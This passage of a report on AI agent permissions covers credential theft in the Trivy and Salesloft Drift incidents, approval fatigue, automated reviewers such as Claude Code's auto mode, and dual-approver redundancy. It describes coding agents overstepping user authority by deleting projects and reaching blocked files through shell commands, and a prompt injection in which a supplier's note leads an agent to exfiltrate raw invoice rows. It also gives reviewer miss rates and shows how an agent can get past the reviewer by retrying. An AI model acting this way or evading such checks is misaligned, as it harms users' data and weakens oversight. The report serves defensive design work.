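- **22 March.** The attacker published two more infected versions through Docker Hub, a site for distributing software, using a separately stolen credential. Someone also made internal Aqua repositories public. Aqua concluded that the attacker had regained access after the first containment.

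The Trivy team later reset every credential and declared all earlier ones invalid, as the maintainer itaysk announced in *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*.

GitHub's advisory traces the March attack to how the team replaced its credentials after the first breach. The team didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time, so the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets. Aqua Security says instead that the replacement was incomplete and left the attacker with still-valid credentials. Both explanations may be true. Neither identifies the credential that let the attacker back in, and *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) still called the route an open question the day after the attack.

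Replacing credentials one after another can fail. Suppose a build system uses three tokens, A, B and C, each of which can start a job that reads every stored secret, and an attacker has copied all three.

1. On Monday the team revokes A and stores a new token, A2. The attacker uses B to read A2.
2. On Tuesday the team replaces B with B2. The attacker uses A2 to read B2.
3. On Wednesday the team replaces C with C2. The attacker uses B2 to read C2.

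The team has now replaced every token on its list, and the attacker holds all the new ones. If the team had revoked A, B and C before storing any replacement, the attacker would have had no working token to read A2 with.

If a team revokes every old token before issuing new ones, the build system stops until the new ones are in place. A team that can't accept this can prepare the replacements somewhere the old tokens can't reach, then switch them all at once. If that is impossible, it should start with the credentials that can read or create others. The team also has to end open sessions and look for accounts the attacker has added, because revoking a stolen token may not end those sessions or remove those accounts.

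The way Trivy used its tokens made all this harder. Proulx found that at least 33 automated jobs across Aqua's GitHub organisation relied on the aqua-bot token, so revoking it could break any of them. He also found that Aqua had never replaced the key from 2019 that it used to sign some of its software packages. The March attack exposed that key as well.

### Approvals that outlive what they approved

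The trivy-action attack also misused an old form of saved approval, the version label. A label such as "0.34.0" points to a particular version of a project's code, but whoever controls the project can point it to different code. Developers who put the label in their build instructions had approved the code it pointed to at the time. When the attacker moved the labels, the developers' build systems ran the new code without requiring a new approval. The real scan ran after the malware, so the output looked normal. According to Proulx, more than 10,000 GitHub workflows referred to trivy-action.

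This resembles Zanzibar's new enemy problem, except that the stale item is an approval of code. The standard remedy is to refer to code by its commit hash, a fingerprint that changes whenever the code does. Both Aqua and GitHub recommend it, but the Trivy attack exposed three weaknesses:

- Some users had fixed the hash of an old version of trivy-action, which itself loaded a second add-on by its label. They got safe code from the first and malicious code from the second.
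- At k8gb, an open-source project, an update program automatically proposed a new hash for trivy-action. The hash belonged to the malicious version, and the project's build system ran it.
- The attacker used a hash too. A change to Trivy's own release instructions fixed the hash of a malicious commit, which looked like good security practice.

A hash guarantees that the code hasn't changed since someone chose it. Somebody still has to check the code, including anything it loads, and check again when the hash changes.

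An agent's "always allow" rule can go out of date when the code it covers changes. Suppose a developer permanently allows the command that runs deploy.sh, and the agent has permission to edit that script. The agent can then change what the script does and run it without another prompt, because the command stays the same. To prevent this, the permission system could store the script's hash with the approval and ask again when the hash changes.

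According to *Trivy Security Incident*, while the Apache Software Foundation investigated, it disabled all the "verified creator" add-ons it had previously allowed because it no longer trusted those approvals. The Foundation, which hosts hundreds of open-source projects, warned that builds might fail and that projects might have to request approval again.

### A standing grant to an AI chat agent

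Companies also give long-lived access to suppliers, whose security they can't inspect. Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, talks to visitors on companies' websites and turns them into sales leads. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let Drift reach those records without anyone approving each request. Salesloft kept all these companies' tokens in Drift's systems, so a thief who got in could steal them all at once.

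Between March and June 2025, an attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code and added a guest user, according to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account.

From 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export data from Salesforce and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations (CyberScoop, *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Google said the attacks then stopped.

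Drift had tokens for other services. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had used some of them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and it revoked those tokens as well. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the attacker also stole tokens for services including Slack, Amazon S3, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. A customer that secured only its Salesforce connection could have left several others open.

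Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, described its losses in detail. The attacker logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August, explored them over several days, and copied the text of the company's support cases on 17 August in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft and Salesforce had revoked the tokens. It found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

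Cloudflare then disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, reconnected them with new secrets and began replacing those secrets weekly. Weekly replacement would have given only partial protection against this attack. If the replacement day were random, it would have fallen between the first login and the main theft about two times in three. Even then, an attacker who could still read Drift's token store might have taken the new token, as in the Trivy example. An attacker who needs only three minutes can also act within almost any expiry period.

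Narrower permissions would probably have protected more. Cloudflare used Drift to let visitors contact the company, which does not seem to require permission to export years of support correspondence. Cloudflare also recommends limiting the internet addresses an outside service can connect from. This can stop a thief from using a copied token on another machine.

Removing unused connections would not have protected Cloudflare, because it was still using Drift. But if a company had stopped using Drift and left it connected, the same token would have exposed it to risk without any benefit.

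### Removing a permission that is still in use

Some out-of-date permissions and approvals remain because people reasonably fear that removing them will break something. On 21 March 2025, engineers at Cloudflare were replacing the credentials that its R2 storage service used to access its storage systems. They left a setting out of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the service. They then deleted the old credentials, which the live service still needed. Cloudflare reported that all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed for 1 hour and 7 minutes.

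In Cloudflare's timeline, the engineers deleted the old credentials at 20:37 UTC, but the service's measurements didn't show a problem until 21:38. The absence of visible problems in the first few minutes after a removal is therefore weak evidence that nobody needed what was removed.

Even a tool for finding unused credentials can cause an outage. In January 2023, Cloudflare began adding a "Last seen at" field to its service tokens because many customers wanted to know which tokens were in use. The change overwrote live tokens and interrupted several services, and Cloudflare had to restore the tokens from a backup.

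Routine replacement therefore needs the opposite order from replacement after a theft. When nobody has stolen the old credential, the team can safely let both work for a while:

1. Issue the new credential and install it.
2. Confirm from the logs that the live service is using it.
3. Disable the old credential without deleting it, so that someone can quickly restore it.
4. Wait long enough for less frequent jobs to run, then delete it.

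After a theft, the overlap in the first two steps gives the attacker time to read the new credential. Before starting, a team should decide which procedure applies. It should also practise revoking everything at once before an emergency occurs.

### Expiry, unused permissions, owners and reviews

Expiry by default is the best way to remove temporary access because nobody has to remember to revoke it. In the Little's law example, it cuts the number of grants in force from about 490 to 50. If a tenth of the tasks overrun by up to a week, people have to make only five extra requests a week.

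Expiry works less well for permanent services, because a service stops if nobody renews its access in time. Engineers often solve this with short-lived credentials that software renews automatically. That limits how long a thief can use a copied credential, but the role it gives access to may be years old and no longer needed. The role needs its own expiry date, with a warning sent beforehand to someone who can extend it.

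Removing unused permissions deals with roles that were too broad from the start. An administrator compares the permissions a role has with those the logs show it used over, say, the past 90 days, and removes the unused ones. This needs little judgement, but it can remove a permission that only a year-end job or a disaster recovery plan uses. Activity is also a poor test of need, because an agent may use a permission once by trial and error and make it look necessary, and requests made with stolen credentials count as activity too.

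A named owner can explain why a permission exists and what will break without it. When the owner leaves, the permission should pass to a named successor or expire. Shared credentials make ownership difficult. Thirty-three jobs used the aqua-bot token, and one person is unlikely to know what all of them needed. If each job had its own narrow token, each token could have an owner, and revoking one would stop only one job.

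Periodic access reviews are slow and tedious, but they can catch a permission that someone uses regularly and shouldn't have. Drift's access to support cases may have been one. However, reviewers may rubber-stamp the whole list without considering each entry, because removing a permission that somebody needs breaks something and leads to complaints, while keeping one that nobody needs usually has no consequences. Reviewers also have other work to do, so they may rush through a list of 490 entries.

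People can fail to remove old access even when they are paying attention. The Trivy team had every reason to be thorough when it was replacing credentials just after a theft, but according to Aqua Security, it left some of the old ones valid. A manager going through a routine quarterly list is unlikely to do better.

The organisation can shorten the list by letting temporary grants expire before the review. It can show reviewers when each permission was last used and ask them to justify keeping it. Most importantly, if nobody answers, it can warn the permission's owner and then let the permission lapse instead of leaving it in place.

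The organisation can also measure rubber-stamping by adding some harmless entries that reviewers ought to remove, such as a former employee's access to an empty folder. If reviewers keep 4 out of 20, the estimated miss rate is 20%. With so few entries, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 44%, so the organisation should combine the results of several reviews before relying on the figure.

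## Deciding which actions a person must approve

A manager may rubber-stamp a list of permissions once a quarter, but someone supervising an agent can face the same temptation hundreds of times a day. Each approval request interrupts other work, and nearly every one is harmless. The organisation therefore has to decide which actions deserve a reviewer's attention. It can do this in four steps:

1. Sort the agent's possible actions by how easily someone can reverse them and how far their effects reach.
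2. Deny dangerous actions that the agent's work never requires.
3. Allow the safe ones by rule, without a request.
4. Send the rest to a reviewer, and show what the action will do as well as the command.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

An action's reach is the set of people and systems it affects outside the agent's own workspace. Together with reversibility, it gives a rough default for each action:

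| | Affects only the agent's workspace | Affects other people or shared systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to reverse | Allow by rule, e.g. editing a file that has a saved earlier version | Allow by rule or use an automated reviewer, e.g. opening a draft change for colleagues to read |
| Hard or impossible to reverse | Use an automated reviewer or a person, e.g. deleting unsaved work | Ask a person or deny outright, e.g. deleting a production database or publishing customer data |

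The same command can belong in different cells. Deleting a file does little harm if Git, a program that records versions of code, has a copy, but the loss may be permanent if it doesn't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Where the report made the outcome clear, 40% of the harm could not be fully repaired, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to repair. People are more likely to report serious damage than minor damage, so the share of all such mistakes that can't be fully repaired is probably lower than 40%.

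Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sorts actions in a similar way in its "auto mode". According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it first allows tools that cannot change anything, such as text search. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services, goes to an automated reviewer.

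The rule for project edits is convenient but depends on the developer's good habits. Git doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, and it can't restore work that nobody has committed (saved as a version). Zhong and colleagues describe agents that overwrote credential files and discarded uncommitted work inside projects where they had free access. A developer can avoid much of this damage by committing everything before the agent starts and keeping secrets out of the project folder.

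Some actions are dangerous enough to deny outright, such as switching off logging or editing the agent's own permission settings. Anthropic's auto mode blocks both by default. Denials work best when they protect a resource instead of matching the text of a command. In 77 of the 290 reports, shell commands escaped the rules that covered an agent's built-in tools. For instance, an agent blocked from reading a file with its usual tool could still read it with the shell command "cat". Similarly, a rule against the command "rm" leaves several other ways to delete a file.

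Allow rules can be too broad in the same way. A user who is tired of prompts might permanently allow every Python command, which lets the agent run any code. Claude Code drops many such rules when auto mode starts, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would bypass its reviewer. Anthropic admits that its list of rules to drop is incomplete. Saved approvals can also become outdated, so they need an expiry date like other permissions.

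An organisation can also reduce the number of actions a person must approve by making more actions reversible. Railway does this for databases by delaying deletions for 48 hours. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that does it for files. YoloFS stores the agent's changes separately and applies them to the real files only after the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command, so the agent can check what the command did and undo it if necessary. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a sensitive file.

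In tests of YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and interrupted the user less. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares reviewers of agents' commands using a related setup, in which the software rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why. Neither approach helps with payments or messages to customers, which take effect outside the file system.

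### Approval fatigue

Anthropic built auto mode partly to counter approval fatigue, and reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of requests.

That figure alone doesn't prove that users have stopped reading, because most requests deserve approval. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and a reviewer refuses 6% of the harmless ones, preferring a different approach. The approval rate is about 93% if the reviewer catches every harmful request and about 94% if the reviewer catches none. When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate is therefore almost useless for telling a careful reviewer from a careless one.

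Reviewers' own accounts are better evidence. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of their habits:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
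- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the respondents were probably less careful than they said. One interviewee who wanted to skip the prompts complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Still, just over three-quarters of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Many of them already sort requests by risk, but they do it in their heads while the prompts keep arriving.

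Fatigue also leads people to switch the prompts off. Zhong and colleagues identified user review as a factor in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, for example because the user had turned on a mode that skips prompts. In 31, the request gave the user too little information (some reports involved both). Most of the 105 therefore didn't involve someone misreading a prompt. One Cursor user disabled its delete protection to let the agent remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports can't show how many users turned off prompts out of fatigue and how many never wanted them, although the researchers blame the number of prompts.

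### What a request should show

Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request shows only a command. A command like "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. Instead of asking only to run "cleanup.sh", a better request might read: "Delete 214 files from the shared Invoices folder. 30 have no backup. You asked the agent to remove temporary files." The reviewer can then see that something is wrong without reading the script.

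The software should work out these facts itself, because the agent's description may be mistaken or misleading. It should also tie the approval to the exact action, and require a new approval if the agent changes the target or any other detail.

Sometimes an accurate description of one action is still not enough, because the harm depends on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, but sending the file breaks the user's instruction.

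Eighty volunteers reviewed requests of this kind, along with some that were plainly forbidden on their own. Each volunteer used one of four designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
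| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the relevant facts. The benefit of arranging them around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, that design reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Reviewers also approved slightly fewer harmless requests as they saw more information, so greater suspicion may explain some of the gain. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, the last two designs did equally badly, with 7 harmful approvals out of 30 each.

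To produce the consequence view, software has to remember where each file's contents came from. When an agent reads files a and b and then writes file c, the software gives c all the origins of both. If L(x) is the set of origins of x, then:

L(c) ⊇ L(a) ∪ L(b).

In the invoice example, the origins of report.csv include the raw rows. The origins of a genuine summary would too, so the software also has to consider which operation produced the file.

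The same software can block actions without involving a person. In tests with a small language model as the agent, it cut successful attacks from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. It detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 16 when its memory of earlier steps was removed. However, the attacks were scripted, and the software had a complete record of the agent's actions. When the record had gaps, it detected 51 of the 80.

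### A reviewer's workload

A clear request still takes time to read. Suppose a reviewer receives 200 requests a day, two of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones they read carefully. The reviewer might read a random tenth of the requests and approve the rest without reading them. Or the organisation could use rules to decide 160 of the requests, leaving the reviewer 40 to read.

| | Read a tenth of 200 | Settle 160 by rule, read 40 |
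|---|---|---|
| Requests read carefully | 20 | 40 |
| Harmful requests among them | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmful requests caught per day | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Harmful requests missed per day | 1.82 | 0.2 |
| Reading time at 33 seconds each | 11 minutes | 22 minutes |

The reviewer reads twice as much and catches ten times as many harmful requests. Reading all 200 carefully would catch no more than reading the 40, and would take nearly two hours.

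This comparison assumes that the rules never allow a harmful request. If they wrongly allow one of the two harmful requests, the reviewer catches 0.9 a day, still five times as many as under the first approach. A real reviewer also wouldn't choose at random, because a request to delete something stands out. The first approach would therefore catch more than the table shows, although the reviewer would have to glance at all 200 requests to find the suspicious ones.

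The 90% is also optimistic. The volunteers knew they were in a study, and even with the best design they caught only about 76% of harmful requests. At that rate, the reviewer of 40 requests would catch about 1.5 harmful ones a day.

### When users write the rules

Somebody has to write the rules that decide those 160 requests. Yan tested whether ordinary users could write such rules, with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an imaginary AI assistant that proposed 18 actions over the same day of emails, travel and purchases. The user's requests called for 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

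Participants used one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. In the third, participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside the categories and ran automatically, but none of them overreached.

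| | Approve every action | Model screens first | User writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142.1 seconds | 120.0 seconds | 128.8 seconds |
| Overreaching requests that people approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. The adjusted difference was 20.1 percentage points compared with approval of every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points compared with the model's screening (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed most of the required actions in all three designs, so the other two groups didn't do better simply by refusing everything.

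The rules were weak mainly because they deferred most decisions. Of the 140 rules participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The group faced 245 overreaching actions. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent the other 199 back to the participants, who approved 133.

If they had approved these requests at the same rate as people who reviewed every action, about 80 would have gone through instead of 133. The design would then have blocked about 61% of the overreach, roughly the same as reviewing every action. The gap therefore comes from how people answered the requests, and the experiment doesn't show why they approved so many. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no requests in it, which left the more permissive people to answer. People may also have relaxed because they had already set rules. Participants reported a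 strong sense of control in all three designs, so feeling in control is poor evidence that a design protects anyone.

Participants preferred "ask" partly because the categories were vague. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the user wanted. Every private-data action in the study overreached, so a "never" rule for that category would not have blocked anything the user wanted. But 23 of 35 participants, who could not have known this when they wrote the rule, still chose "ask".

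Overreach isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, and most people in every group approved it. Without that action, the approval rates for overreaching requests are about 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. The simulation lasted only about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or data at risk. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment ended, but the difference was slightly larger among the original 94 participants.

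When a model screened out some of the harmless requests, people were no better at refusing the overreaching ones. Seven of the ten requests they saw were overreaching, compared with seven of 18 for people who reviewed every request. Removing harmless requests saves time, but it doesn't necessarily improve judgement about the rest.

Yan suggests that software could turn a user's repeated answers into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a preference. A tired user might also confirm the proposed rule without reading it, so it seems safest to propose such rules only for actions that are easy to reverse.

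Rules based on consequences also need software that can identify which tools have those consequences. Yan built a language-model classifier that uses each tool's name, description and expected inputs. On 100 new tools, it matched the human label for the main action on 90 and for the full set of actions on 69. With a "never" rule in force, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. The test set deliberately included ambiguous tools, so accuracy might be higher on ordinary ones. But nobody tried to fool the classifier with a misleading description, and it classifies what a tool can do in general, not what a particular request would do. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. These errors didn't affect the results of the experiment with participants, which used labels Yan had fixed beforehand.

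### Anthropic's automated reviewer

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but it makes mistakes of its own. Claude Code's auto mode uses a model to judge each action that the simple rules don't settle. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode is the default on every plan from version 2.1.283, so many users now depend on it without choosing it.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes the results that tools return, where an attacker might hide instructions. The reviewer first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking. If this judgement flags the action, the reviewer considers the same information again, reasoning step by step.

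Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate on overeager actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, and its 95% interval is about 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later. It leaves out any that nobody noticed, and the reviewer might miss more of those. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, the reviewer missed 5.7%.

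To see what these rates mean in use, suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. The reviewer misses 17% of the 10, so about 2 pass and 8 don't. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, which is about 40. Of roughly 48 blocks, only 8 are right, or about one in six. For a share h of harmful actions, a miss rate m and a false-alarm rate f, the share of blocks that are right is:

h(1 − m) / [h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f].

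If 100 of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about two in three of the same reviewer's blocks would be correct. A team that sees mostly false alarms therefore can't conclude that the reviewer is bad, and should be wary of switching it off for that reason. The quick judgement alone would miss about one fewer harmful action, but it would block about 850 harmless ones.

False alarms matter less here than they would with a human reviewer, because a block doesn't stop the work. The software sends the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user. This limit matters because retries give an agent pursuing a harmful result several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent,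 so the actual figure may differ.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent might then overwrite the history of the shared code. The reviewer treats the request as consent, although the user never mentioned anything so drastic. Anthropic has tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every fix it found did more harm than good. AmPermBench, a later test with deliberately ambiguous prompts, also found that automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond the user's authority, according to Yan.

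Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than running an agent with no approvals, but arguably worse than a person who checks every action carefully. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. That seems right, though few people review carefully all day. It is sensible to let the automated reviewer handle actions of moderate risk and have people approve the few that are both far-reaching and hard to reverse. The most critical of these may need two reviewers.

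### Measuring attention with test requests

Planted entries can test the people who review approval requests, as well as those who review access. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a change of task or more training for the reviewer. Unlike the approval rate, the share of canaries missed directly shows how often a reviewer approves bad requests.

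If a reviewer approves a test request, the software must block it before it can do any damage. Tests should resemble real harmful requests and vary in form, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Repeating the request "delete production database" every time, for example, would measure very little.

Ten tests are enough to detect serious inattention but not small lapses. Suppose the organisation investigates whenever a reviewer misses three or more out of ten:

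| Reviewer's true catch rate | Chance of missing three or more |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7% |
| 80% | 32% |
| 50% | 95% |

A reviewer who catches half of the harmful requests will almost certainly trigger an investigation, but one who catches 80% probably will not. One test a day would give a usable result in two working weeks.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking how long people spend on each request. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be less attentive, although experienced reviewers may just have become faster. They propose grouping related actions so that a person can review a finished piece of work at once. This reduces interruptions but suits only actions that someone can still reverse at the end.

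The position paper, which doesn't test these methods, acknowledges that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data for other purposes. If pay or promotion depends on the tests, reviewers may protect their scores by refusing anything unusual. The organisation should therefore also track how many harmless requests reviewers refuse, and respond to poor results first by reducing the workload or improving the requests.

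### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act recognises part of this problem. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that enables human overseers, among other things, to understand a system's abilities and limits and to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on its output. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

Being aware of a bias doesn't give a reviewer more time or a clearer request. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The organisation using the system usually decides how many requests each reviewer must handle, and the provider may have no control over that.

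Article 14 won't cover many agents because they aren't high-risk systems under the Act. High-risk systems include certain systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, so an agent that helps choose job applicants may qualify, while one that tidies code probably won't. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in these listed areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

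## Adding a second approver or a release sign-off

One person's approval may not be enough for the most serious actions, such as deleting a production database or releasing a new AI model. Amazon, for example, made peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption. Requiring a second person follows the principle of separation of privilege, which protects against both mistakes and dishonesty. It protects less if the two approvers don't check independently.

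### Two reviewers in numbers

Suppose a careful reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests. If a second reviewer also misses 10%, and the two make their mistakes independently, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful requests get past both.

Real reviewers are rarely that independent. They may read the same incomplete summary or share a wrong assumption, such as that a database has a backup. Suppose shared causes like these make the second reviewer miss half of the harmful requests that the first one misses. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the first reviewer misses 100. The second misses 50 of those for the shared reasons and 10% of the other 50, which is 5 more, so 55 requests (5.5%) get past both.

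Reviewers may also rely on each other. One skims because a colleague will look later, and the colleague skims because somebody has already looked. If this raises each reviewer's miss rate to 25%, the first misses 250 requests. The second misses half of those for the shared reason and a quarter of the rest, so about 156 get past both. For a miss rate m and a shared fraction s:

share missed by both = m × [s + (1 − s) × m].

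| | Each reviewer misses | Harmful requests that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One careful reviewer | 10% | 10% |
| Two independent reviewers | 10% | 1% |
| Two who share half their misses | 10% | 5.5% |
| Two who rely on each other but share no misses | 25% | 6.3% |
| Two who do both | 25% | 15.6% |

A pair with either problem alone still does better than one careful reviewer, but a pair with both does worse. The pair loses its advantage once each reviewer's miss rate exceeds about 17% if they share half their misses, or about 32% without shared misses.

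An AI model that reviews the work of another copy of itself is probably especially likely to miss the same problems that copy missed, because both had the same training. Adding a second reviewer also blocks more harmless requests. If each reviewer independently refuses 5% of them by mistake, almost 10% have to be resubmitted.

### Sagan's argument against simply adding guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. *Redundancy* means having spare components so that a system still works when one fails. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's argument at length. The argument has three premises.

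**Extra components can cause a failure that disables everything.** Engineers call this a common-mode error. Sagan's example is a jet in which 40% of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. Suppose each engine has an unrealistically high 1% chance of failing on a flight. The chance of losing all power is then 1% with one engine, 0.8% with two and 1.2% with three. Similarly, each guard added at a nuclear site might be working for the attackers.

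Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that more guards also make it possible to require two people for any critical task, so that no single traitor can cause a disaster. Requiring two approvers to agree likewise makes an attacker's job harder, whereas adding people who can each approve alone gives the attacker more accounts to steal.

**People make less effort when they think others will make up for it.** Sagan called this social shirking. Machine parts don't know that they have a backup, but people do. Bunn accepted that shirking happens but pointed out that nobody had public data on its strength, and that the result depends on how one models it. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn thought it more plausible to multiply everyone's effectiveness by a fixed number.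 The models give these chances that at least one guard succeeds:

| Guards | Subtract 15 points per extra guard | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A second guard helps in all three models, even Sagan's. Their results differ for the third and later guards. However, none of the models accounts for guards missing the same problem.

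**People take more risks when they feel protected.** Sagan called this overcompensation and used it to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Managers at the booster rocket manufacturer at first supported postponing the launch because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first. The cold stiffened both seals. Similarly, a team might submit a riskier change because it expects the reviewer to catch any problem.

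Sagan's reading of Challenger is disputed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers were following established rules about acceptable risk, and that the engineers didn't have enough data to support their warnings under those rules.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* tested the three premises in a computer simulation. With infiltration by traitors, security rose at first and then fell. Neither shirking nor overcompensation alone made security worse than before, though shirking wasted effort and increased the damage from infiltration. Security recovered when managers' ability to supervise guards grew with the number of guards. These results partly reflect the model's assumptions, since shirking could never reduce a guard's effectiveness below 55%.

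Ghaffarzadegan also describes an objection by Apostolakis, who doubted that extra guards count as redundancy unless each one can do the whole job. Similarly, if a lawyer and a security engineer both approve a release, it has two signatures, but perhaps only one person has checked each risk.

Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to check how approvers behave, but it doesn't show that a second approver usually does harm. The designer Don Norman added a fourth problem in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004): dedicated workers bypass controls that stop them from getting work done.

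### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide better evidence than nuclear sites, because nurses give medicines all day and researchers can count the errors. Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a dose before a patient receives it.

A children's hospital in Sydney required two nurses to check most medicines independently, without telling each other what to expect. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Errors included departures from hospital policy as well as wrong drugs and doses.

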